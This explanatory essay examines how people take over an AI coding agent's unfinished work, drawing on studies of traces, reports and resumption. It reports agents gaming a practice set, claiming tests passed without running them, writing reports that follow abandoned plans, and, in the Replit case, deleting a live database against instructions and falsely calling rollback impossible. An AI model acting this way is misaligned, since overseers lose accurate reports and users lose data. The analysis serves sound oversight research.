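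A failed command matters most when no later command did the same job. If the server had denied the agent access to the billing logs, the successor would know that the diagnosis was based only on the code.

Readers can also mistake an attempted change for a completed one. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 sessions in which Khan used a coding agent for ordinary work at Intel. Of the 3,548 edits the agent requested, 40 (1.1%) failed or never completed. In those cases, anyone who reads the request but skips the result will believe the file changed.

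Missing checks were far more common. The agent marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files for them, and for 57.8% of them it ran no check between the edit and the mark. Khan and Kumar K S also estimate that 23.4% of episodes with code edits, where an episode runs from one human prompt to the next, ended without any check after the last edit. The plausible range is 17% to 36%. The sessions all came from one developer, who also judged what counted as a check.

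That judgement was hard to make. Khan at first overlooked many real checks, such as loading a changed module to see whether it worked, because they did not look like tests. As the rules for recognising checks improved, the share of episodes classed as unchecked fell from 42.1% to 25.1%. Khan also made the opposite mistake, treating copying a script to a server as running it. A successor reading somebody else's session could easily make both errors.

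### Facts that no record holds

Some answers are missing because nobody recorded the information. For example, nobody recorded the second billing job, so somebody has to list the jobs on the old server to find it.

The log also lacks events from after the run, and a long time can pass before work on the task resumes. In the Intel sessions, when the agent opened a file last changed in an earlier session, the median gap was 8.8 days. More rarely, an entry is missing because the agent tampered with its own log.

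Working from a list of questions helps here because unanswered ones stand out. The invoice trace reads like a complete story about retry code, and someone going through it from start to finish may not notice that it doesn't show what is running now until they try to answer that question.

### Finding one fact in a long trace

The successor can also miss a fact that is in the records, and this becomes more likely as the records grow. The 45 Intel sessions contained 20,577 tool calls, or about 457 per session. A reader who checks 100 results at random from an average session has roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any particular one. Searching improves the odds only if the reader knows what to search for. Searching for "error" will turn up many failed commands, but there is no obvious search term for an edit to the wrong file.

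The viewing tool may also omit part of the record. Khan and Kumar K S considered tools that load only the last 24 hours of activity or the first two megabytes of a transcript. Of their 45 sessions, 19 lasted longer than 24 hours. Only six transcripts were over two megabytes, but the text beyond that limit made up 48.1% of all the data.

People also give each part less attention when there is more to read. The best evidence comes from human code review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. These reductions compound, so ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a file closely and have nothing to say. The study also found that files with more comments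 were no less likely to need bug fixes later.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that readers miss things late in a sequence, even a short one. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The researchers had planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the participants. One defect was a discount rule that left out a boundary case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. Position made no clear difference for the other defect, a missing statement that let the program run on into the wrong case. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Most participants said afterwards that they did not think position had affected them.

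An agent's trace is harder to read than five short files. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take to find facts in one. The paper introduced a viewer that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and output files, and compared it with the standard dashboard for the same agent. Eight participants each read two runs, one in each viewer, and answered 14 or 15 factual questions about each run. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how long each part took, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong.

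Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the standard dashboard. Both viewers contained the same information, so the gain came from how it was arranged. The largest saving, 74 seconds per question, was on questions about output files. Eight people is a very small sample, AgentGUI's developers ran the test, and one score of 50% on the standard dashboard accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

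The result for the standard dashboard is perhaps more informative for takeovers. At 145 seconds each, 15 questions take about 36 minutes, which is longer than three of the four runs, which had lasted 23 minutes or less. Participants still got a fifth of the answers wrong, although the researchers had given them time to explore the viewer and told them where to find the relevant information. The researchers also had to correct their own answer key, dropping one question that turned out to have no correct answer and accepting a second interpretation of two others.

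A real successor has a harder job than these participants, because nobody supplies the questions. In one of the runs, an agent writing instructions to help a model answer medical questions copied answers from its practice set into the instructions, which then scored 100% on that set and 42% on the real test. Someone taking over this work would need to know about the copying, but might have no reason to look for it after seeing the perfect score.

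### What people read when they could read everything

Developers who use agents often choose not to read the trace. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Reviewing the finished work was the form of oversight they discussed most, and they had developed four shortcuts for it.

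Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the changes, summaries or explanations for anything that looked odd, and tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language learned only that month, after reviewing each line and deciding it "looked legit".

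The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work. That is fair for the developers they interviewed, who gave their agents small tasks and often drafted the plan with the agent, so they already knew the original request and roughly what should have changed. A successor who relies on the plan and the tests doesn't have that background, and in the invoice case both would point to the retry code. The interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are in general, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One participant did read and approve every line of code that would go into a larger system, because other people's decisions depended on it.

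Agents also seem to draw people's attention from the code to the running product. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) compared programming with an agent to programming with AI that does not act by itself. With the non-agentic AI, people most often wrote a prompt, read the output and then went to the code, while with the agent they most often went straight from the prompt to the app. The app shows the live state, but only in the parts that people open. The billing program's screens could look normal while a second copy ran on another machine.

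### Reading a fact and still losing it

A successor may find the right line and then forget or misunderstand it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four paid close attention while planning the task, and most reread the conversation to check the agent's plan. They paid less attention once the agent started producing code and messages. One said, "I'm not reading all of that," and two others looked around the room until the agent had finished.

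The engineers then answered questions without access to the code. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise what the first function did. Forgetting the number of functions is harmless because anyone can reopen the file and count them, but being unable to explain the first function is more worrying, since the engineers had accepted the script as finished. With four people and one task, the study is too small to show how often this happens. But the engineers were in the room for the whole run, which suggests that being present does not guarantee Level 1 knowledge.

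*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. In the experiment, 36 participants each used an agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

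Participants easily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

The researchers also traced where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect.

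In five of those 35 cases, the participant had the evidence on screen but did not realise what it meant. In one task, the function was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund should give a balance of zero, so any other number reveals the fault, but only to someone who has worked out what the balance should be. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26 of them. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

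Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second half, but they recognised defects more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. More experienced Python programmers also did better, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

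A recent visible failure may also make people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, a successor who reads a trace ending in a long run of successes is less likely to notice the next problem.

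These participants were reviewing a short function they had requested minutes earlier. Someone taking over a task that ran for hours has more to read and has seen less of it, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Returning to a task and inheriting one

Programmers need time to resume even their own unfinished work. Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. The time between a programmer's return and the first edit was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions with edits, and over 30 minutes in about 30%. At the one company where the recordings were detailed enough, programmers visited an average of seven places in the code before changing anything. Some of them were probably starting new tasks, so the researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on the effort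 of resuming.

Programmers resumed faster when they continued with the last piece of code they had edited. They resumed within a minute in 35% of those sessions, probably because the code reminded them of what they had been doing. Psychologists call this kind of reminder a cue. Parnin and Rugaber describe an experiment in which people took longer to resume a task after someone moved the mouse pointer from the last button they had clicked to the corner of the screen. The pointer's position contained almost no information, but people associated it with what they had intended to do next.

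A successor who never worked on the task has no such memory, so this kind of cue is useless to them, as are many notes. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume their work. A note like "Retry thing, ask finance" may be enough for the person who wrote it, but someone who inherits the task has to find out which retry it means and what finance was supposed to answer.

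Habits from one's own work can also mislead someone taking over a task. In the recorded sessions, programmers looked at the code's version history before their first edit only 4% of the time, although the recordings missed anyone who checked it outside the editor. People who remember their last change seldom need to look it up, but someone who didn't make the changes has few other places to learn what happened and when.

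Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described this difference. One compared reviewing an agent's code to reading "somebody else's handwriting". Another wanted to make a change as small as a font size but spent quite some time working out the code first. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also identifies maintaining an understanding of code one did not write as a demand of supervising agents.

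A person who starts an agent and goes away comes back partly to resume their own task and partly to take over the agent's work. The Intel sessions include 195 returns after more than half an hour of inactivity, with a median gap of two and a half hours. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to preserve line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet. An hour later the agent reports that it has finished, but it has fixed only the preview. With the right cue, the person can remember the request, but they can't remember the edits because the agent made them while they were away.

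Hapuarachchi and Edwards want to supply the cue by giving each project a permanent virtual room in Minecraft or a programming tool. They have no evidence yet that this helps anyone but themselves, and they warn that a familiar desk may make people feel they understand work they have not checked. In one of their screenshots, the label above a desk still reads "working" after the agent has finished. They plan an experiment that will count a return to a project as successful only if the person can state the original goal, explain what changed and give the agent a suitable next instruction.

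## Working out why the agent did it and whether it served the goal

Suppose the person taking over the invoice task has listed the jobs on every server and found both copies of the billing program. They have the main facts, but they still have to work out whether the second copy explains the duplicates, why the agent blamed the retry code, and whether its edits help. This is Level 2, which means connecting the goal, the agent's decisions and the results.

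The edited files and passing tests serve the goal only if the agent was right to blame the retry code. Someone who knows the goal and the results, but not that the agent blamed the retry code, can't tell whether the work was useful.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides long research runs in the same way. Its goal level is what the run was for, its decision level is what the agent chose and set aside, and its artifact level is what the agent produced. These levels are different from Endsley's, and a reader needs all three to reach Endsley's Level 2. In the paper's invented example, a researcher asks an agent to find out overnight why a prompting technique improves accuracy on some tests but not others. By morning the agent has run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct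 answers. Both are consequential decisions, meaning choices the agent made without asking that change the result or its meaning. A researcher who doesn't know about the threshold could misinterpret every accuracy figure, even when quoting it correctly.

### Why a log explains decisions badly

A reader of the trace can see the agent's next action in the next entry, but it is much harder to find out why the agent chose that action over another. To explain why the invoice agent edited the retry code, a reader needs to know which other causes the agent considered, what it had seen by then, why it rejected the alternatives, and which later steps depended on the choice. These details may be hundreds of entries apart, and some may be missing from the trace.

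Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. They estimated that making sense of a run took them from 30 minutes to over two hours. For one participant, whose runs typically lasted 5 to 30 minutes, understanding a run took longer than the run itself.

All 12 participants struggled to reconstruct what the agent had decided and why. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another described the agent's silent choices as "forks in the road" where it could have made five different decisions, and thought it should have reported these choices because they were matters of taste. Participants said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question. Several had built their own aids. One kept the research objectives in a file that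 the agent had to consult at every review, and drew a matrix by hand to see which hypotheses had held up for which brain areas.

Asking the agent to explain itself helps if the successor already knows which decision to ask about. But successors often don't know that the agent made a particular decision, such as setting a scoring threshold, so they don't think to ask about it.

The agent's plan is also an unreliable guide. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 2,646 where a stated plan could be compared with the log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, since an agent may learn something halfway through that makes the plan obsolete. Developers were no more likely to modify the agent's code afterwards when it had departed further from its plan. A successor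 therefore needs to know why the agent changed its plan, not just that it did.

The closing report is unlikely to explain a particular action, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents describe the work they had intended to do. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. The measure also partly produces the result. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report can't score as closer to the plan than to the log. Only sessions with a departure can get such a score, so some association would appear even if agents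 ignored their plans when writing reports.

In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had only searched the text of the test files and had never run them. A reader who had seen "run the tests" in the plan would have found the report believable.

### Unstated assumptions

An agent can make a consequential decision without describing it as one. Suh and colleagues interviewed a researcher who discovered by accident that an agent had set the sample limit in an experiment to 20 instead of 2,000. The number was in the code, but nothing marked it as a choice. Another researcher confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan and only later found an implementation error that affected the result. A third noticed that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious.

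*AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an implicit assumption in generated code as something the request does not state but the code treats as true, when at least one alternative would also satisfy the request and lead to meaningfully different code. For example, a request to store passwords may not specify how to scramble them. An agent that picks an old, weak method and one that picks a strong method have both done what the user asked.

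The invoice agent assumed that only one program was sending invoices. The request didn't include this, but the repair works only if it is true. An agent that allowed for several senders would have written different code, perhaps a database rule that rejects a second invoice for the same order. Searching the trace for "assume" would probably find nothing, because the agent had no reason to mention something it had never questioned. The successor has to infer the assumption from the change itself, by asking what must be true for it to stop the duplicates.

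### Abandoned options

A diff doesn't show abandoned options. *Lore* (2026) uses the term "decision shadow" for everything a commit loses this way, including the reasons for rejecting alternatives, the constraints and the known weaknesses.

Software projects have this problem even when people do all the work. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) searched commit messages, discussions, code comments and reviews for the reasons behind 63 commits from 2021 or earlier in five open-source projects. It found the goal of the change for 61 commits and the need for it for 34. It found alternatives for only nine, the selected alternative for four, and constraints for none.

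The reasons were also scattered. In one commit message, a developer announced that the project was dropping support for a networking feature but didn't explain why. The explanation, a fault in Android 4.4 that could crash programs, was in a code comment and two problem reports. One of those reports also listed the workarounds that developers had considered. Finding, labelling and summarising such material for the 63 commits took about 83 hours.

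Some gaps may be harmless, since developers making a small change may never have considered an alternative. People also wrote these commits, and an agent that writes out its reasoning may record more options than a busy developer. But that reasoning can be incomplete, and the successor may have to search a very long trace for one sentence about a rejected option.

An option the agent rejected can be worth finding, because it is sometimes the one that would have worked. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent judges the options against its own premises, which can include conclusions that it drew while working and that the task never stated.

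Suppose the invoice agent had considered the database rule and rejected it as unnecessary because it had already found the faulty retry code. If both billing jobs use the same database, the rule would have stopped the duplicates whatever their cause. Changing the retry code would be enough only if retries were the sole cause, as the agent assumed. Someone who finds the rejected rule in the trace gets a better repair and learns which assumption to doubt, neither of which they could get from the diff alone.

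### Drawing the run as a tree

Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace for reviewing finished research runs, to make such choices easier to find. Its main feature is a trajectory tree, with the research goal at the root and one node for each turn by the agent. Branches show the paths that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and give the reason for each path it ruled out. Clicking on a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, what it produced and how it intended the step to advance the goal. Reviewers can also step through the turns in order.

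Atlas also displays the agent's papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings as a list, a timeline, topic clusters, a comparison table, a two-axis plot and a graph of how they relate. Each item links to the decisions that produced it. In an invented example, a researcher sees that one cluster contains few papers and checks the tree to find out why. The agent had ruled out that direction because it considered the question underspecified, and the researcher decides to return to that direction.

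A tree of the invoice run would have "one invoice per customer" at its root and the retry code on the branch the agent pursued. If the agent had considered the database rule, the rule would appear as a rejected branch with the agent's reason attached. The old server would still be missing, because the tree includes only options the agent considered.

To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers for two research goals each from their own work and had an agent carry out one run for each goal. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and produced 170 papers, experiments and other items. Each researcher had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. The order varied between researchers. Both interfaces held the full transcript and everything the agent had produced, and both let researchers ask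 the agent questions.

Participants then rated their agreement with statements about the choices they could see and understand. The median on this measure of decision transparency was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. All 14 participants preferred Atlas for telling what the agent had decided and why. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace, and 13 of the 14 reported less workload with Atlas.

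The transcript in the standard workspace also included the deferred and ruled-out paths, but participants often failed to notice them. Because the information was available in both interfaces, Suh and colleagues conclude that the difference lay in how easily people could read it. The AgentGUI experiment suggests the same.

Six participants later used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the trajectory showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Without that data, the result may not answer the participant's research question at all. This is a single case, and a careful reader of the ordinary transcript might also have found the failure.

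### How much the ratings show

The Atlas study measured how well people felt they understood a run but did not check whether their understanding was correct. A participant could agree strongly with "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made" after reading a false reason. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that Atlas makes verification more accurate or research better. One of the three statements behind the transparency score is about whether people could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. Atlas shows those directions on the screen, so a higher rating for that statement is unsurprising.

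*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews of ways to measure awareness. It found the most evidence of validity for methods that use questions with right and wrong answers, and it recommends SAGAT, Endsley's freeze-and-question technique, as the current best practice. Zhao and colleagues did score answers in their AgentGUI experiment, but most of their questions were about facts such as which files the agent had produced. Neither experiment therefore tested whether a better display helps people understand an agent's decisions.

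*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested how well people understood the code of a website they had worked on with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Agent users did worse than chatbot users at recalling names from the code, recognising pieces of it and identifying the purpose of a function. The two groups did about equally well at explaining how a change in the code would affect the website, although those questions may have been too easy. If the difference is real, a person can know how a product behaves without knowing what its parts are for, and ratings of overall understanding could easily hide that gap.

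Atlas's designers also ran the study, and participants may have wanted to please them. *Yours is better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Novelty can also bias preferences. *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) gave 48 people pairs of products that worked identically but looked different, with one labelled "old" and the other "new". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new".

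These biases make the unanimous preference for Atlas weaker evidence, but they probably don't explain the whole gap in ratings. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the "new" label raised ratings of a search engine by at most 7.1%, and people rated the chatbot they preferred at most 11.6% higher than the other. The median ratings of Atlas and its rival for decision transparency differed by more than two points on a seven-point scale. But the visible difference between Atlas and its rival was much larger than a change of label, so it may have raised expectations more.

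The runs people reviewed in the standard workspace also contained more items, an average of 190 compared with 151 for Atlas, mostly because the agent had retrieved more papers. The numbers varied so much that this difference could easily be chance, but having more to review may have added to the workload in the standard workspace.

The source of the reasons matters more to a successor than any of this, because the agent wrote them itself. A clear tree could make a poor explanation more convincing, and people may accept a decision because the process behind it looks plausible. The instructions for the runs also told the agent to list two or three deferred paths whenever it chose a direction, unless only one path was plausible. The average run had 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out ones. An agent required to list options may include some it never seriously considered, while an ordinary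 coding agent without such instructions may record hardly any. The ratings therefore come from runs unusually well suited to a tree. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests monitors that pick out consequential decisions from outside the agent.

Even with these instructions, the reasons were sometimes missing. Two people who used Atlas for a week looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only the sequence of steps. Suh and colleagues suggest that future versions should also record the criteria for a decision, including why it suited the goal.

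### Whether the results serve the goal

Atlas helped least with working out whether the run served the research goal, which is what a successor most needs to know. Five of the 14 participants rated both interfaces the same for connecting the run to the goal, though the other nine favoured Atlas. Some found the two about equally useful for judging whether the findings addressed the goal or contradicted one another. One said they could look at the final documents "with equal ease" in both.

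The runs may also have given participants little to judge. Of the 28 runs, 19 contained no item that Atlas classed as a finding, although they did include experiments and written syntheses. Even a run with many findings would require the reader's judgement. Lou and colleagues point out that people often have to judge an agent's output by whether it suits its purpose, and that two reasonable people may disagree. For example, a reader can see from a tree that the agent chose a strict scoring rule, but needs to know the subject and the purpose of the research to decide whether the rule was too strict.

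The invoice case has a clearer standard of success, since each customer should get one invoice. But the agent's evidence would be the same whether or not its diagnosis was right.

| Claim | Evidence | Would the evidence look the same if retries were not the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the retry code | The diff | Yes |
| The edited code passes its tests | The tool results | Yes |
| A late answer can make the program send a second invoice | The original code | Yes |
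| Retries caused the duplicates that customers received | None | There is nothing to compare |

The first three claims are true and make the fourth plausible, but the code shows only that retries could produce duplicates. To show that they did, the agent would have needed evidence about the actual invoices, such as a timeout in the billing log just before each duplicate. The trace contains no such check, so the successor should treat the diagnosis as a guess, however confidently the agent stated it.

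Agents make this mistake in other business tasks. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested a coding agent in the kind of software companies use to manage orders, suppliers and invoices. The agent completed simple jobs almost as well as a person, but failed on tasks with complex decisions and constraints. One of the four types of failure was overconfidence, which the researchers describe as "code-level success mistaken for task-level success".

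Some of the agent's edits may be worth keeping even though its diagnosis was wrong. The retry code may well contain a real fault that would eventually cause a duplicate. If so, the successor might keep the repair and deal with the old server separately. The longer timeout is harder to justify, because the agent proposed it only to stop duplicates it had wrongly blamed on retries. Knowing which results depend on a mistaken decision lets the successor discard those and keep the rest.

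This matters more as a task gets longer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. The researchers attribute this to mistakes that the agent doesn't notice and then builds on. Agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work, so asking the invoice agent to double-check its diagnosis would probably not help much. Agents recovered part of the loss when they were told once that something was wrong, but not when they started fresh without that information. Someone who hands the invoice task to a new agent should therefore tell it that the retry diagnosis is unproven, or it may accept the three edited files as a sound basis for the next change.

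## Predicting what will happen next

By now the person taking over the invoice task knows that two copies of the billing program are running and that the agent blamed the wrong cause. Level 3 means using that knowledge to predict what happens next. A successor needs to predict three things: what the systems will do if nobody acts, what the successor's next step will cause, and what the agent would do if resumed. A successor could get one right and miss another, for example by knowing that duplicate invoices will go out tonight but not foreseeing that switching off the old server will stop another job that runs there.

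### If nobody acts

Systems keep running while a task waits for its new owner. To predict what they will do, the successor needs to know the schedule of every job on every machine, the work already in queues, and anything else that starts automatically, such as a release program that deploys merged code each evening. In the invoice case, both copies of the billing program will run at their next scheduled time, and customers will get duplicate invoices regardless of what anyone decides about the timeout. If somebody has already merged the agent's three edited files, the new retry code may also go live that night.

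A fault like the second copy can last a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studied failures that raised no alarm in one AI agent system in regular use. Faults in the code tended to be short-lived, because a test or the next run caught them. The faults that lasted for weeks were in places where no test runs, including how programs were arranged across machines and mismatches between the settings and what was actually running. People found roughly 70% of the failures by reading what the system had sent out. The study covered a single system and excluded anything that tests had caught in advance, so it can't show how useful tests are overall. But a forgotten job on an old server closely resembles the faults that lasted, so the safest forecast is that it will keep running until somebody stops it.

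### Why the records are weakest here

A trace ends when the agent stops, but the consequences of a mistake may come later. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by agents operating desktop applications. In 602 of them, the mistake became obvious in the recording, a median of 17 steps after the agent made it. In 361 of those runs, it became obvious only at the last step. Anyone who took over after the mistake but before it became obvious would have had a record that contained the mistake but no clear sign of it.

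Agents also describe what they intended as if it had happened, which leads to wrong forecasts. In one of these runs, an agent tried to type a command, but the text never reached the terminal. Although the screen showed an empty prompt, the agent described the command as still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps. Someone who read only its reasoning would predict that the command was about to finish. Another agent had to schedule five events with invitations in a shared web calendar, but created them in the computer's own calendar program. The events were visible on that machine, so a reader might expect people to attend, but nobody had received an invitation.

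The records get older as the person reads them, and some of the researchers Suh and colleagues interviewed needed hours to go through a single run. If the billing program ran every hour, a successor who spent two hours reading the trace would miss two batches of invoices, and a list of running jobs made at the start would be two hours old by the end.

Some facts go out of date much faster than others. The original request and the diff of a finished edit will be the same tomorrow, but a queue can empty in seconds. Other people may also be working on the same problem. Suppose someone in finance cancels yesterday's duplicate invoices by hand while the successor is still reading. If the successor then runs a script that cancels one of each customer's two invoices, it may cancel the only valid one left. The successor therefore has to recheck whatever its next step depends on just before taking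 that step, even if it checked an hour earlier.

### After the successor's next step

To make the second forecast, the successor must know what depends on the thing it is about to change. The effect of approving the longer timeout is easy to predict because the timeout doesn't affect the second copy. The effect of stopping the copy on the old server is harder to predict. If both copies bill every customer, stopping one ends the duplicates. But if the old copy also bills a few customers whom the new one leaves out, those customers will stop getting invoices, and they are unlikely to complain.

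The successor also needs to know what they can undo if the forecast is wrong. Version control makes it easy to restore an edited file, but deleted database rows can be restored only if a backup exists. The company can send a correction to an invoice that a customer has received, but it can't recall the original. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies, and another that emailed a colleague a work plan and deadline it had made up. A successor can order one more trophy and apologise for the email, but neither action restores the earlier state.

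The chance to undo something may also expire. A shop will cancel an order only before it ships, and many companies delete backups after a fixed period. A handover note can record how to reverse each change, but the successor has to check whether that method still works.

### The Replit database

An agent's statement about what people can undo is a forecast, and it can be wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version,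 would not work.

The rollback worked. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* quotes Lemkin's posts from the time, in which the agent had called a rollback impossible because it "had destroyed all database versions". Lemkin then wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Nolan says that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may mean that he started the rollback without the agent. In both accounts, the data came back and the agent had been wrong.

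The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start documentation, a rollback can also reverse database changes. But SaaStr reported in its own account of the incident that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying, but this lack of access is enough to explain this particular false statement, because the agent could know which commands it had run without knowing what backups the platform kept.

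Lemkin could have made matters worse by believing the agent, because a Replit rollback discards everything done after the saved version, including the user's own edits. If Lemkin had spent a week re-entering records by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work. SaaStr says that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Nolan that, in hindsight, they would have challenged what the agent said about the database.

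Lemkin had worked with the agent for over 100 hours, so this wasn't a takeover from logs alone. But a successor who read the same sentence in a summary would have had even less reason to doubt it. Replit has since given its agent access to the documentation, which should make this error less likely.

In the same case, SaaStr's team had not realised that the preview and live versions of its app depended on the same database. Anyone who thought they had separate databases would predict that a command run in the preview could damage only test data.

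### If the agent resumes

Predicting the agent's behaviour starts with checking what it still has permission to do. SaaStr says it warned the Replit agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but the agent kept making changes. Someone who read only its instructions would have predicted that it would leave the database alone, but its permissions allowed it to delete the database. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can specify which actions need their approval, but some let it decide more for itself, partly to save time. A successor may inherit settings that someone else chose for a different stage of the work.

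Within those permissions, the invoice agent will probably keep acting on its current theory. If the successor approves the longer timeout, the agent will presumably change it, run the tests again and report success. If the successor refuses without giving a reason, the agent may look for another way to reduce repeated requests, because it has not learned that retries are not the cause.

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents resume a run that already contains a mistake. Six agents attempted long tasks in office, shopping and other applications, and annotators found the step where each failed run first went wrong. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, so that each run contained just one. The researchers then replayed each run to as many as six points, from the mistaken step to 25 steps after it, which gave 2,250 starting points in total. From each point, they let the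 same agent continue for up to 100 more steps. They presented the history to the agent as its own and did not warn it that anything was wrong.

The study measured error awareness as the share of takeovers in which the agent, in its early reasoning, recognised a problem with the work it had inherited. Task completion was the share in which at least one of three attempts met every requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness, 44.0% at five steps after the mistake, but completed none of those tasks. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion, 25.5% at 20 steps, where its awareness was 16.2%.

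In some cases awareness rose while completion fell:

| Agent | Steps after the mistake | Error awareness | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20 to 25 | 16.2% to 21.0% | 25.5% to 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 to 25 | 18.8% to 27.3% | 7.7% to 0.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0 to 15 | 24.7% to 30.4% | 6.4% to 3.7% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the damage becomes easier to see as it spreads, while its cause becomes harder to find. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after the mistake they could no longer see it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is a weak test of it because each distance used a different set of cases. The number of cases fell from 602 at the mistake itself to 231 at 25 steps, and the later sets contained only mistakes that had stayed hidden long enough. Between 20 and 25 steps, both measures fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B.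 A person can scroll back through a trace, so the screenshot limit does not apply to them in the same way.

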